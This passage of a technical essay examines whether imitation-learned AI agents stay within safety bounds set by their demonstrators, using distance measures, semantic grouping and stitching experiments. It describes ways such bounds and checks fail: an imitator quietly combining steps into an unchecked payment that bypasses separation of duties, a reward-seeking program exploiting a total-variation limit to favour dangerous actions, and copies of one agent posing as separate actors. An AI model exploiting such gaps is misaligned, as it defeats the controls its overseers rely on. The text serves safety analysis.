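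Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) call this a collapsing function in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. Theirs maps both "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" to the answer Paris. We can then ask whether an imitator's $\hat P^f$ is close to the demonstrators' $P^f$. Two clerks who never type the same sentence can still have identical distributions over descriptions.

### Grouping never moves two distributions further apart

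The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event:

$$\mathrm{TV}(\hat P,P)=\max_E|\hat P(E)-P(E)|=\tfrac12\sum_\tau|\hat P(\tau)-P(\tau)|.$$

The data-processing inequality says that grouping outcomes can't increase this distance or the KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{TV}(\hat P^f,P^f)\le\mathrm{TV}(\hat P,P),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\hat P^f\,\Vert\,P^f)\le\mathrm{KL}(\hat P\,\Vert\,P).$$

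To see why, merge two outcomes that have probabilities $a$ and $a'$ under one distribution and $b$ and $b'$ under the other. For total variation, the merged difference is at most the sum of the separate ones, since surpluses and deficits can cancel:

$$|(a+a')-(b+b')|\le|a-b|+|a'-b'|.$$

For KL divergence, the matching fact is the log-sum inequality:

$$(a+a')\log\frac{a+a'}{b+b'}\le a\log\frac{a}{b}+a'\log\frac{a'}{b'}.$$

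Any grouping is a series of such mergers. So if an imitator is within $\varepsilon$ of the trajectory-level mixture in total variation, then for every behavior $E$,

$$\hat P(E)\le P_{\text{mix}}(E)+\varepsilon\le\max_iP_i(E)+\varepsilon.$$

This is the imitation claim with an allowance for training error, and like the mixture bound it holds for every grouping at once.

The memoryless imitator from the payments office shows how much grouping can hide. These are the probabilities of everything that can happen in one session, in twelfths:

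| Actions in the session | Clerks | Imitator |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4 |
| Registers only | 4 | 2 |
| Approves only | 4 | 1 |
| Pays only | 4 | 2 |
| Registers and approves | 0 | 1 |
| Approves and pays | 0 | 1 |
| Registers, approves and pays | 0 | 1 |

The distances depend on how the rows are grouped:

| Grouping | TV | $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\Vert\,\hat P)$ | $\mathrm{KL}(\hat P\,\Vert\,P)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
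| All seven rows | 0.58 | 0.92 | infinite |
| Unchecked payment or not | 0.08 | 0.09 | infinite |
| Any payment or not | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The converse fails, because a close match on one grouping doesn't imply a close match on a finer one. In the last row, the clerks and the imitator match perfectly on whether money goes out, but only the imitator makes unchecked payments.

Sometimes the lost detail is unimportant. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, describes a model that assesses patients. With one prompt, it answers "urgent review" with probability 0.45 and "immediate escalation" with probability 0.15. After a rewording that leaves the facts unchanged, the probabilities are 0.20 and 0.40. The total variation distance between the two distributions over phrases is 0.25, but the probability of an urgent answer is 0.60 both times. A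 different grouping could hide a missing check rather than a choice of synonym, and the inequality would still hold.

### What a trajectory bound is worth after grouping

The average training loss has a direct connection to behaviors. As *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) notes, KL divergence obeys a chain rule, which the Hellinger distance does not. The divergence between two distributions over trajectories is the expected sum of the divergences at each step. For an imitator, $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\Vert\,\hat P)$ is therefore its total excess loss, meaning its loss beyond that of a perfect imitator. Pinsker's inequality turns this into a total variation bound,

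$$\mathrm{TV}(\hat P,P)\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\Vert\,\hat P)}.$$

If a session has 50 actions and the excess loss is 0.001 nats per action, the total excess loss is 0.05 nats, so the imitator can be at most about 16 percentage points more likely than the clerks to perform any given behavior. Lowering this limit to one percentage point would require an excess loss of at most 4 millionths of a nat per action. We can't calculate the excess loss from a training run because we don't know what loss a perfect imitator of real people would have.

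Grouping can't increase the squared Hellinger distance, so the bound of Foster and colleagues also carries over. If $D^2$ is their limit on the distance between whole-trajectory distributions, then for every behavior

$$\hat P(E)\le\left(\sqrt{P(E)}+D\right)^2.$$

An imitator with 1,000 on-off settings trained on 100,000 sessions has at most about a 1.4% chance of doing something the clerks would never do. For something the clerks do in 0.1% of sessions, the bound is about 2.2%, which allows the imitator to be 22 times as likely as the clerks to do it.

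The choice of distance matters most for rare behavior. A total variation limit of 1% allows an imitator to do something in 1% of sessions that no demonstrator would ever do. A finite $\mathrm{KL}(\hat P\,\Vert\,P)$ rules this out. Cohen and colleagues proved a finite bound on this divergence for their learner that asks for help, as long as the true model stays in its top set. They point out that any event that can happen under the imitator can then also happen under the demonstrator, though the reverse may not hold. By the data-processing inequality, the imitator still can't produce an event that is impossible under the demonstrator, however the events are grouped.

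Cohen and colleagues (2024) show a problem with using total variation as a limit. They consider a reward-seeking program that must stay within a total variation limit of its base policy. Even if the base policy is a perfect imitator, the program makes an action more likely only when that action maximizes its expected reward. When maximizing reward is the dangerous behavior, the program uses all the change the limit allows to make dangerous actions more likely.

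### Four descriptions of one session

Suppose an imitator registers a stationer, approves the stationer's $40 invoice and pays it, all in one session. Whether this behavior is new depends on the level of description.

| Level | Description | Has a clerk done this? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact keystrokes | Types the stationer's name and address, opens invoice 58213, pays $40.00 | No |
| Single steps | A registration, an approval and a payment, each taken separately | Yes, each one daily |
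| Whole sequence by one actor | One actor registers a supplier, approves its invoice and pays it | No |
| Moves company money | Money leaves the company's account | Yes, daily |

The bound concerns what the clerks would do in the imitator's place, and their records are only evidence of that. But whether we ask if a clerk did "this" or would do "this", the word has no fixed meaning until somebody chooses a level of description.

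The answers alternate because three of the levels sort whole sessions and the fourth sorts single steps. From keystrokes to whole sequences to moving money, each level merges groups from the one before, so once the answer becomes yes it stays yes. The single-step level is outside that scale. It discards the fact that one actor took all three steps, which is the only thing wrong with the session.

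If a company defines behavior by keystrokes, every honest session is also new, because every invoice has its own number. Blocking all new behavior would then block all work. If the company defines behavior only as moving money, it would never block a payment, because the payment clerk pays suppliers every day.

The records can show when a grouping is too fine. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, borrow the Good–Turing estimator from ecology, where it helps to estimate how many species a survey has missed. It also estimates the chance that the next observation belongs to a group nobody has seen:

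$$\Pr(\text{new group})\approx\frac{\text{groups seen exactly once}}{\text{observations}}.$$

When sessions are described by their keystrokes, each of the 100,000 is unique, so the estimate is 100%. If they were described by the supplier's name and the actions taken, perhaps 2,000 groups would appear only once, so the estimate would be 2%. When they are described by whole sequences, the clerks' records contain three groups, each seen many thousands of times, so the estimate is zero.

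Fine groupings also need more data. With $K$ groups and $n$ independent sessions, the average total variation distance between the observed frequencies and the true probabilities is at most $\frac12\sqrt{K/n}$. Registering, approving and paying can combine in eight ways, so with 100,000 sessions the average error is below half a percentage point. With a million groups and the same number of sessions, the bound is uninformative because it exceeds 1, the largest possible total variation distance.

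No test of this kind shows when a grouping is too coarse. The description "moves company money" easily passes both tests, but it leaves out separation of duties. People can notice the omission only if they already know that separation of duties matters.

### Consequences, plans and actors

Grouping by consequence seems closest to what people care about. In an example from Cohen and colleagues (2024), the event is that the next action, given everything that has happened so far, will probably have the effect of sending an email to the White House. The event covers any wording and any email program. But deciding whether a history belongs to it requires a prediction about the world, which may be wrong. Grouping by consequence can also be too coarse. If the stationer is genuine and the company owes the $40, an unchecked payment has the same result as a checked one. The harm in not checking is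 that the company would also have paid a stationer who didn't exist.

Grouping by plan structure would catch this, because the description keeps the types of steps, their order and the fact that they concern the same supplier, and drops only names and amounts. However, the result depends on where a trajectory starts and ends. An imitator that registers the stationer on Monday, approves the invoice on Tuesday and pays on Wednesday has produced three ordinary sessions. The company could describe whole weeks instead, but it would then have 52 trajectories a year to learn from rather than many thousands.

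A description of the whole office's week also has to record who did each part, or else every supplier will appear to have received an unchecked payment. This is simple enough for people but much less clear for programs. If the company runs three copies of the same imitator under three logins, the records will list three actors with perfectly separated duties, but the same forged invoice would probably fool all three copies. Treating the copies as one actor solves this, but then all the work in a fully automated office would count as unchecked.

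Cohen and colleagues' (2022) bound for an imitator that asks for help covers actions and observations, but not the record of whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose each action. A session in which the imitator registers a supplier and a clerk approves the invoice therefore counts as the same history as one in which the imitator does both. This makes sense if the aim is for events to unfold as they would have without the imitator, but an auditor would want to tell the two sessions apart.

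### Grouping short answers by meaning

The remaining option is to ask a judge whether two outputs mean the same thing. For short answers, researchers have tested this extensively as a way to detect when a language model is making something up. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, have a model answer the same question ten times. A second model then puts two answers in the same cluster if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, so is the other. Adding up the probabilities in each cluster $c$ gives a distribution over meanings, and the semantic entropy is

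$$\mathrm{SE}=-\sum_cP(c)\log P(c).$$

Suppose a model gives three wordings of "Paris" a probability of 0.3 each and "Rome" a probability of 0.1. The entropy over wordings is 1.31 nats, which looks like a lot of uncertainty. The entropy over meanings is only 0.33 nats, because the three wordings together give Paris a probability of 0.9.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this on 30 combinations of models and question sets with short factual answers. Given one right answer and one wrong one, semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning, assigns the wrong one higher uncertainty about 79% of the time, compared with 69% for entropy over wordings.

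Even when answers are grouped by meaning, how finely to separate them depends on the purpose. Asked when a television company launched its digital service, the model sometimes answered 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the method put the answers in different clusters and wrongly rated the model as unsure. That distinction is too fine for a trivia question, but it might be right for an invoice with a payment deadline.

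Later methods differ in how finely they group answers. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), an overview of the field, describes a language model as a more flexible judge than an entailment test. Whoever writes the model's instructions decides which answers count as the same. The instructions in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) tell the judge to ignore hedging, so "I guess Paris is the capital" belongs with "Paris is the capital". In the payments office, that rule would merge "I guess this supplier is genuine" with "This supplier is genuine". *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) instead converts answers into lists of numbers and groups those with a similarity above 0.75, a threshold chosen after native speakers evaluated the results.

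McCabe and colleagues compared several methods with a person's groupings of answers to 131 questions, each of which had several correct answers. When the answers to a question had more than one meaning, the entailment methods agreed with the person on 84% to 85% of pairs of answers. For one method based on numerical similarity, agreement fell from 82% to 66% as the radius for joining answers grew from 0.05 to 0.15. When the person thought all the answers meant the same, the entailment methods separated 11% to 20% of pairs. These error rates are tolerable for spotting an unreliable answer, but far too high for certifying that an imitator does something less than once in a thousand sessions.

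They also found that ten answers usually give too low an estimate of semantic entropy, because some meanings don't come up. This matters more for safety than for trivia. Ten samples have a 99% chance of missing a behavior that occurs once in a thousand. Other criticisms concern the uncertainty score more than the clusters. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) objects that small changes to a model can greatly alter the probabilities it assigns to texts, and *Semantic Energy* (2025) argues that entropy-based measures fail in some scenarios.

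### From answers to plans

Longer outputs are harder to group because, as Farquhar and colleagues note, two long passages may agree on some points and not on others. They broke biographies of 21 people into 150 factual claims and tested each one separately. This works for biographies because a false date of birth is false whatever the rest of the text says. Breaking up a plan this way would mean judging each step separately, and registering, approving and paying all look ordinary as single steps.

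Small differences between near-equivalent behaviors can also add up. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) adds a claim to a cluster if it and at least one member entail each other, then uses a second procedure to break up large clusters. A rule that needs only one match could group paying $40 with paying $40,000 if the judge treats $40 as equivalent to $45, $45 as equivalent to $50, and so on.

Entailment also compares only the meanings of sentences, regardless of how people use them. The registration clerk's honest "I have checked this supplier" and an imitator's false copy therefore entail each other. A judge could tell them apart only by also reading the session log, but it would then be judging conduct, and none of these tests provides evidence about judgments of conduct.

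Nakkiran and colleagues report more encouraging results about imitation itself. They asked whether a model trained only to predict tokens also learns sensible probabilities over meanings. A model is calibrated in this sense if, among questions where it gives its most likely answer a 70% probability, that answer is right 70% of the time. Models with only pretraining were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Models with further instruction training were not reliably calibrated, and neither were pretrained models that reasoned step by step before answering.

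They explain this by which errors training can easily correct. If a model gives answers 70% probability but is right only 60% of the time when it does, making every wording of those answers less likely would reduce its loss, so training should make this change. But the model has to start adjusting at its first token, so it must be able to predict then how likely it is to give such an answer. They prove that, however wordings are grouped into answers, a model is calibrated exactly when no change of this kind would reduce its loss. They conjecture that training reaches this point when the change is easy to learn.

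This kind of correction seems unlikely to work for an unchecked payment. While registering a supplier, the imitator would have to predict how likely it was to approve and pay the invoice many steps later. That prediction is more like the step-by-step answers, where calibration failed, than the one-word answers. Calibration is also an average over many questions, so it doesn't prevent large errors on particular ones. Still, the result is evidence that learning from wording can produce the right distribution over some descriptions without anyone asking for it.

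Dixon advises anyone measuring meanings to declare the groups before looking at the results, and to keep a separate group for everything that fits none of them. The same advice applies to behaviors. In the patient example, 5% of the probability is on responses that fit none of the declared groups. Dropping those responses and rescaling the rest would raise the urgent share from 60% to 63%. Dropping the separate group would be worse in a safety test, because behavior that nobody anticipated will tend to fall into that group.

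### Using "harmful" as the grouping

The simplest grouping for safety divides behaviors into harmful and harmless. By the data-processing inequality, an imitator close to the clerks' mixture does harm about as often as the mixture does. This grouping avoids the question of what counts as new, because it depends on whether an unchecked payment is harmful, not on whether anyone has made one before.

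Two groups are too few, however. Suppose the clerks mistype an amount in 2% of sessions and do nothing worse. An imitator that mistypes in 1% of sessions and makes an unchecked payment in another 1% has the same overall rate of harm. Somebody has to compare the rates at each level of severity, as in the subtractive bound, and decide whether an unchecked payment is worse than a typing error. The typing error may be worse if it sent $40,000 to the wrong account and the unchecked payment was for a genuine invoice.

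A fallible judge makes the difference between the imitator and the clerks look smaller than it is. If a judge flags 90% of harmful sessions and 5% of harmless ones, a true difference of 10 percentage points shrinks to 8.5. This follows from the same inequality, which also holds when the grouping is partly random. For rare harms, false alarms are the bigger problem. If one session in a million is harmful, this judge raises about 55,000 false alarms for each harmful session it catches.

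A developer with a reliable judge of harm could also use it to check every session and block the harmful ones. This would work whether or not the program had learned by imitation, so it is fair to ask what imitation would add.

A bound proved over trajectories would cover harms that nobody can define yet, because it applies to the set of harmful sessions even if no one can specify which sessions those are. The company only has to trust that its clerks would seldom do harm in the imitator's place. Defining harm as whatever the clerks would never do doesn't achieve this, because that definition counts all harmless new behavior as harmful and all of the clerks' bad habits as acceptable.

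But this coverage comes from matching the clerks closely over whole trajectories, and a company can't get it by checking only the behaviors it lists. For example, the memoryless imitator registers, approves and pays exactly as often as the clerks do.

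## Whether trained imitators recombine in practice

The memoryless program that makes an unchecked payment in one session in twelve is hypothetical. Researchers have also trained real imitators on demonstrations whose paths cross, and recorded where the imitators went.

The experiments test two abilities that are easy to confuse. The first is joining by chance, where an imitator with no goal happens to start out like one demonstrator and finish like another. The second is joining on request, where an imitator is given a goal that it can reach only by joining parts of two demonstrations. An imitator can have the first ability without the second. Joining on request gives much more control to whoever sets the goal.

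### Robots at a crossing

Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *GTI*, tested both abilities, first in a small simulation. A point starts near one of the top corners of a square, passes through a narrow gap in the middle, and ends near one of the bottom corners. A hand-written program supplied 1,000 demonstrations, all of which went either from the top left to the bottom right or from the top right to the bottom left.

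The experiment compared three imitators. The plain clone receives only its current position. The goal-conditioned clone also receives the position where it should end up. The third imitator, the first stage of the paper's own method, repeatedly predicts where a demonstrator might be a short time later and moves there. It picks at random among the plausible futures, so it can leave the gap on either side. Each imitator made 100 runs from each of ten starting points.

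| Imitator | Runs that reached a bottom corner | Share of those that changed sides, as demonstrated | Share that stayed on one side, which is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain clone | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Goal-conditioned clone | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| GTI, first stage | 77.2% | 68.9% | 31.1% |

The plain clone joined two demonstrations in all 1,000 of its runs. It always takes the same action in the same position, so it didn't split evenly at the crossing as the clone in the five-state example does. A run from the top left probably came through the gap slightly left of center, where the nearest demonstrations were heading for the bottom left. The goal-conditioned clone never joined two demonstrations. In half its runs, the goal was a corner on the side where it started, and it never reached that corner.

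They then used a real robot arm, which people steered with a smartphone. In one task, the arm picks up bread from the table, puts it in a bowl and puts the bowl in an oven. In the other, it uncovers a container, moves bread from the container to the bowl and puts the bowl on a plate. Both tasks reach a point where the bread is in the bowl. Nobody demonstrated moving bread from the table to the plate or from the container to the oven.

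When given no goal, the first-stage imitator completed 71.4% of its runs from the table, and half of those ended at the plate. It completed 46.7% of its runs from the container, and 42% of those ended in the oven. The plain clone rarely produced these new combinations this time. None of its successful runs from the table ended at the plate, and only 10% of those from the container ended in the oven.

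The cameras may explain why the plain clone behaved so differently on the robot. In the simulation, two runs look identical once they reach the same position. In the kitchen, a discarded lid may still be visible when the bread is in the bowl, and it shows which task the run began with, so a program without memory can keep following one demonstration. Similarly, a payments screen that showed who had registered the supplier would help a clerk with no memory.

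To produce joined behavior on request, Mandlekar and colleagues collected 50 successful first-stage runs from each start, labeled each run with its final image as the goal, and trained a goal-conditioned clone on them. They then ran the clone 20 times for each combination.

| Start and goal | Clone trained on the human demonstrations | Clone trained on the first stage's runs |
|---|---|---|
| Table to oven (demonstrated) | 60% | 50% |
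| Container to plate (demonstrated) | 50% | 70% |
| Table to plate (new) | 0% | 80% |
| Container to oven (new) | 0% | 50% |

With only 20 runs each, a score of 50% is consistent with a true rate of about 30% to 70%, but the change from zero is too large to be luck. The second clone used the same network and training method as the first and differed only in its data, which now included joins that had happened by chance.

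This is also a concern for language models, because developers already train new models partly on the output of older ones. If an older model sometimes combines two people's behavior by accident, those combinations become demonstrations for the next model.

Mandlekar and colleagues chose tasks whose demonstrations cross and designed their method to exploit the crossings, so their results don't measure how often imitators join parts of different demonstrations when nobody wants them to. The plain clone in the simulation is better evidence for that, because nobody designed it to join demonstrations.

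### Asking for a route that nobody took

Ghugare and colleagues studied joining on request in mazes. They first found that a popular set of maze tests barely measured it, because most start and goal pairs tested also appeared in the training data. Earlier imitators could therefore score well without joining anything.

One study built new data in which programs moved around separate, slightly overlapping regions of a maze, then tested whether imitators could get from a place in one region to a place in another. It used three mazes, each with a rolling ball and with a four-legged "ant". Both of the goal-conditioned imitators tested struggled, one that sees only the current state (RvS) and one that also sees recent history (Decision Transformer). Giving the Decision Transformer 10 million recorded steps, ten times as many as before, hardly helped it in the ball mazes, and adding layers didn't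 help either. The study's theory predicts this, since more data from the same programs still contains no journey from one region to another.

A small change to the training data did improve RvS on five of the six tasks. For half the training examples, the procedure takes a recorded run from A to B, finds another run that passes close to B, and picks a later point on that run, C. It then trains the imitator as though the action taken at A had been a step toward C, which it usually is.

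It also helped in a task with two keys. One demonstrator always collected the first key and another always collected the second. In the test, the imitator was asked for a score that required both keys, so it had to combine the two demonstrators' behavior.

Ghugare and colleagues also investigated why unmodified imitators occasionally succeed. They trained ten Decision Transformers on a five-state example, and three of them reached a goal that required joining. Those three had learned to ignore the goal and always go up from the starting state, which happened to be right. The other seven ignored the state and went right whenever they saw that goal. When the data was changed so that ignoring the goal no longer helped, all ten failed. In a second example, successes fell from ten out of ten to none.

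Gavenski, Meneguzzi and Rodrigues (2026), in *Beyond Mimicry*, raise a related problem with average scores. An imitator that starts somewhere new may succeed by reaching familiar territory and then replaying what it memorized. They rightly consider such a success weak evidence that the imitator can combine skills. This problem matters less for a safety bound, because a route that no demonstrator would take breaks the bound regardless of why the imitator took it.

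One might expect reinforcement learning to join runs better, because some of its methods pass information backward from each state to the ones before it, across different runs. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, using programs that carry boxes around a grid. In training, the programs had to move the boxes from one quarter of the grid to an adjacent quarter. In the test, they had to move them to the diagonally opposite quarter.

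A method of this kind, temporal-difference learning, did almost perfectly with one box but failed every time with four, partly because the program could drop a box too early and create an arrangement that was not in its training data. Methods that learn only from the results of complete runs did badly even with one box. But most of those methods also did well in a different test, where one of three boxes always stayed in place during training and all three had to be moved in the test.

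These programs learned by trial and error from 500 million steps of their own experience, so the results don't directly concern imitation. But Bortkiewicz and colleagues found that larger networks joined experience much better under both kinds of training, so it is harder to be reassured by Ghugare and colleagues' finding that extra layers didn't help.

### Robots that follow written instructions

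Newer robot imitators take their goals as written instructions and do considerably better. In *MESA*, Wilcox, Chang and colleagues (2026) trained several models on 7,000 simulated demonstrations of 70 tasks for a one-armed robot, and on 6,833 demonstrations of 57 tasks for a two-armed one. They then tested the models on 20 new one-armed tasks and 15 new two-armed tasks, made from steps the models had seen separately. Some tasks combined familiar objects in new ways, and others required a longer sequence, such as moving two things instead of one.

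| Model | One arm, familiar tasks | One arm, new combinations | Two arms, familiar tasks | Two arms, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, pretrained on robot data | 62.8% | 46.7% | 68.7% | 37.5% |
| π0, pretrained on robot data | 43.1% | 27.5% | 45.9% | 18.4% |
| PG-FM, no robot pretraining | 30.7% | 17.7% | 43.8% | 17.9% |
| Diffusion policy, trained from scratch | 1.6% | 0.3% | 13.0% | 5.7% |

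The drop from familiar to new tasks doesn't isolate the difficulty of recombination, because a two-step task would be harder than a one-step task even if it were familiar. Wilcox and colleagues include matched familiar versions of some other tests, but not of the new combinations.

π0.5 carried out nearly half of the one-arm combinations, although its earlier robot training may have included similar ones. PG-FM had no earlier robot training and still carried out almost 18%. It started from a model trained on images and text, which probably helped it interpret the instructions.

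Every scene also contained objects for other tasks that the models could have performed. The published rates imply that π0.5 completed one of those other tasks in roughly 11% of its one-arm runs on new combinations, and completed no task at all in another 43% or so. So it seems to have had more trouble carrying out the new combinations than understanding which one it should do.

Wilcox and colleagues' software generated many of the demonstrations by combining parts of human ones, so the training data already contained examples of recombination that the models could learn from. Training on a wider variety of tasks didn't reliably help. Adding demonstrations of 736 other tasks left π0.5 at 45.6% on the new one-arm combinations, slightly below its original score.

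Gavenski and colleagues call current imitators "sophisticated memorisation machines". That fits the goal-conditioned clones in the mazes much better than it fits π0.5.

### Chess without the blunders

Chess provides a different kind of evidence because its rating system shows whether an imitator plays better than everyone it learned from. Zhang and colleagues started with about a billion games from the website Lichess and kept only those by players rated 1,000 or below. They trained a small language model to predict the written record of each game, one character at a time, and trained two more models with rating caps of 1,300 and 1,500. The models were given no board, rules, or information about which moves were good.

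Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, 100 at each of three levels. A model lost if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. Zhang and colleagues tried sampling temperatures from 0.001 to 1.5, where 1 is ordinary sampling.

At a temperature of 0.001, the models with caps of 1,000 and 1,300 both reached a rating of about 1,500. A player rated 500 points above an opponent can expect to score about 95% against them, so the model capped at 1,000 was far better than anyone in its data. It beat its cap only at low temperatures, as the paper's theorem on ordinary sampling suggests. The model with a cap of 1,500 didn't beat its cap at any temperature.

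To find the source of the improvement, Zhang and colleagues had Stockfish estimate the first model's chance of winning after different moves. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the average chance by only 2.15 percentage points, but in some positions the gain was over 5 points. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%. Weak players often play sensibly until they make one terrible move, and different players make different terrible moves, so the most likely move tends to be a sensible one.

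This also suggests why the third model failed to improve. In positions that came up often, players' choices varied less as the rating cap rose. If stronger players tend to make the same mistakes, a majority vote keeps the mistakes.

Unlike joining skills, averaging out errors can work with a single demonstrator. A low-temperature copy of a player who blunders on a random 5% of moves would never blunder, just as the approval clerk's copy never sends back a matching invoice. Zhang and colleagues proved a general version of this for an expert who sometimes acts at random.

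They also proved a case that requires several people. One player might be perfect in openings and another in endings, with each picking randomly among 30 legal moves in the other part of the game. A model trained on both would give the best move a probability of about 52% in either part, and every other move under 2%. With ordinary sampling, it would play the best move as often as either player does on average. At the lowest temperature, it would play a perfect opening followed by a perfect ending, which neither player could do.

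The chess experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from each mechanism. Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement to removing errors, and say the experiment offers no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts. This seems right. The result still matters for the imitation claim, because these models play well over a whole game more often than anyone they imitate. They exceed a limit on how often a behavior occurs, but nothing suggests that they found a new kind of move.

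### Combining what different writers know

Abreu and colleagues tested denoising, selection and generalization separately by creating a fictional world of people, places and organizations. They trained language models on paragraphs that simulated experts wrote about this world.

In the denoising experiment, each expert knew a random 20% of the facts and was wrong about the rest, and different experts made different errors. A model trained on the answers of 100 experts got more than 80% of the facts right when it always gave its most likely answer. With ordinary sampling, it was about as accurate as a single expert.

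In the selection experiments, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts but wrote mostly about those. With enough experts, the model's answers became almost perfect. Neither result requires combining facts, because each answer is a single fact that at least one expert knew.

Generalization does require combining different experts' knowledge. Each expert knew one cluster of facts, and answering a test question took a fact from each of two clusters, as with naming the city where Ana's employer has its headquarters. Abreu and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model on 6 million paragraphs of single facts. To teach it to answer this type of question, they added 80,000 examples in which the same expert knew both facts.

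The model learned the single facts almost perfectly but correctly answered only 34% of the questions that combined two experts' knowledge. A simple guessing rule, such as giving the most common answer of the right type, would get 20%. Varying the wording of the single facts raised the score to 37%. Letting the model write down the intermediate step before answering raised it to over 60%.

The written-out answers are probably the closest of these results to recombination in text. An answer might read "Ana works for Borealis. Borealis has its headquarters in Oslo." One expert could have written the first sentence and another the second, but no expert knew enough to write both. In most cases, the model seems to have continued as the second expert, whereas a model that treated its own first sentence as evidence of who was writing would have continued as someone who doesn't know where Borealis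 is.

Abreu and colleagues observe that naming the intermediate step turns generalization into selection, because each sentence then needs only one expert's knowledge. Writing out steps, as many current models do, may therefore make harder combinations easier. But the question in their test asked for the combination, so the test doesn't measure how often the model combines experts' knowledge when it writes freely.

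### A fact that no document states

A model can also infer a fact that appears nowhere in its training data. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) took chat models whose earlier training covered ordinary geography and trained them further on distances between known cities and an unknown "City 50337". One document might give its distance from Sydney, for example. No document stated that City 50337 was Paris, but the models could infer it from the distances.

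The experiment used five hidden cities, with about 5,000 documents for each. All the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometers from the hidden one, so that a model couldn't rely on a close neighbor, and the distances contained small errors. The researchers trained ten copies of GPT-3.5, with different names for the hidden cities. When asked which city a name stood for, the models were right 56% of the time on average. When choosing between a typical food of the hidden city and foods from neighboring countries, they gave the right one a probability of 57%. They did this without seeing the distances again or writing out any reasoning.

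The models had less success when they had to combine several things they had inferred. In one task, they learned 19 simple functions, such as adding 14, from examples of inputs and outputs. They could often state what a function did, but when they had to apply one function after another, they beat the baseline by only 6 percentage points, compared with 20 when they had to add or subtract functions. In another task, unlabeled examples came from two functions at once, and the models seldom identified both. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both models attempted.

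Treutlein and colleagues thought these abilities were too unreliable to matter much for the safety of models at the time. They also made the task easier by training only on relevant documents, which in ordinary training text are scattered among a great deal of irrelevant material.

The main limitation of this experiment as evidence about recombination is that the documents came from one program, not from people with different habits. The experiment shows that a model can learn a fact even when every statement of it has been removed from the training data, but it doesn't show whether a model would carry out a sequence of actions that nobody in its data carried out.

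An earlier experiment tested behavior more directly. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) recounts that Berglund and colleagues trained a model on descriptions of Pangolin, a fictional chatbot that speaks German. When they prompted the model as Pangolin, it answered in German. An imitator may therefore do something that its demonstrators only described.

### Follow-ups on newer models

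Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, ran experiments on five well-known language models and concluded that the models draw both correct and incorrect inferences from new facts by associating things that occurred together, whether or not one causes the other. For example, if the training data describe several people who live in Paris, speak French and happen to play chess, a model may reasonably infer that another Parisian speaks French, but also infer without good reason that she plays chess. In the same way, a model could attribute one clerk's duties to another because their names appear in the same records.

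There is some evidence that models track where information comes from. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reviews studies in which models absorbed more from sources that had proved reliable than from unreliable ones. This ability is part of what a model needs to keep different people's behavior separate, but distinguishing millions of authors is much harder than distinguishing reliable sources from unreliable ones.

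Work from 2026 has mostly examined why models fail to combine two facts they can recall separately. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained models that answered 97% of single-fact questions correctly but failed on questions like "When was Y's closest friend born?". They tried nine ways of adding examples that combined facts, and these helped with new questions about the people in the examples but never with questions about anyone else.

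This may partly explain Abreu and colleagues' 34%, since their 80,000 examples probably mentioned many of the people and places in the test. Treutlein and colleagues' models had a different advantage on the food question. Once a model had identified Paris, it could use what it had already learned about Paris from a vast amount of ordinary text.

According to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), a network's early layers may correctly find the intermediate fact, such as who the friend is, but the later layers often don't use it. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) tested networks on questions whose intermediate name appeared in none of the two-step training examples. An ordinary transformer answered almost none of them. They designed a network that passes the intermediate name back through the same layers for a second round. Two of its three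 versions answered almost perfectly when training covered only the answers. When training covered every token, as it does for language models, accuracy rose and then declined, even though the network still stored both facts.

Scaling up models improves their results only slowly in these tests. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, had to combine two facts stated directly in a short prompt. The best ones were right about half the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of that advantage.

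These results concern fairly small or specially built networks that have to answer without writing down intermediate steps. They give some reason to think that a network won't internally assemble a complicated plan from facts scattered across its training data, but much less reassurance about a model that can write the plan out.

The mathematical proofs that AI systems produced in 2026 are new as wholes, but developers also trained those systems with reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from the proofs what imitation alone would have produced. The chess models are much weaker evidence of creativity, but they are better evidence about imitation because they learned only by predicting recorded games.

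### What each kind of learner would probably do in the payments office

A plain clone that sees only the current screen would probably register a supplier and then approve that supplier's invoice, just as the clone in the simulated crossing went on to the wrong corner. How often it did this would depend on what the screen showed, since even a small trace of who had done the earlier steps might keep it imitating the same clerk.

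A goal-conditioned clone would be less likely to do all three jobs when asked. No session in its training data includes both a new supplier's registration and a completed payment, and the maze results suggest that more records of the same kind wouldn't help. It could learn to do all three if the company added artificially joined sessions, or trained it on the output of a program that already joined them by chance.

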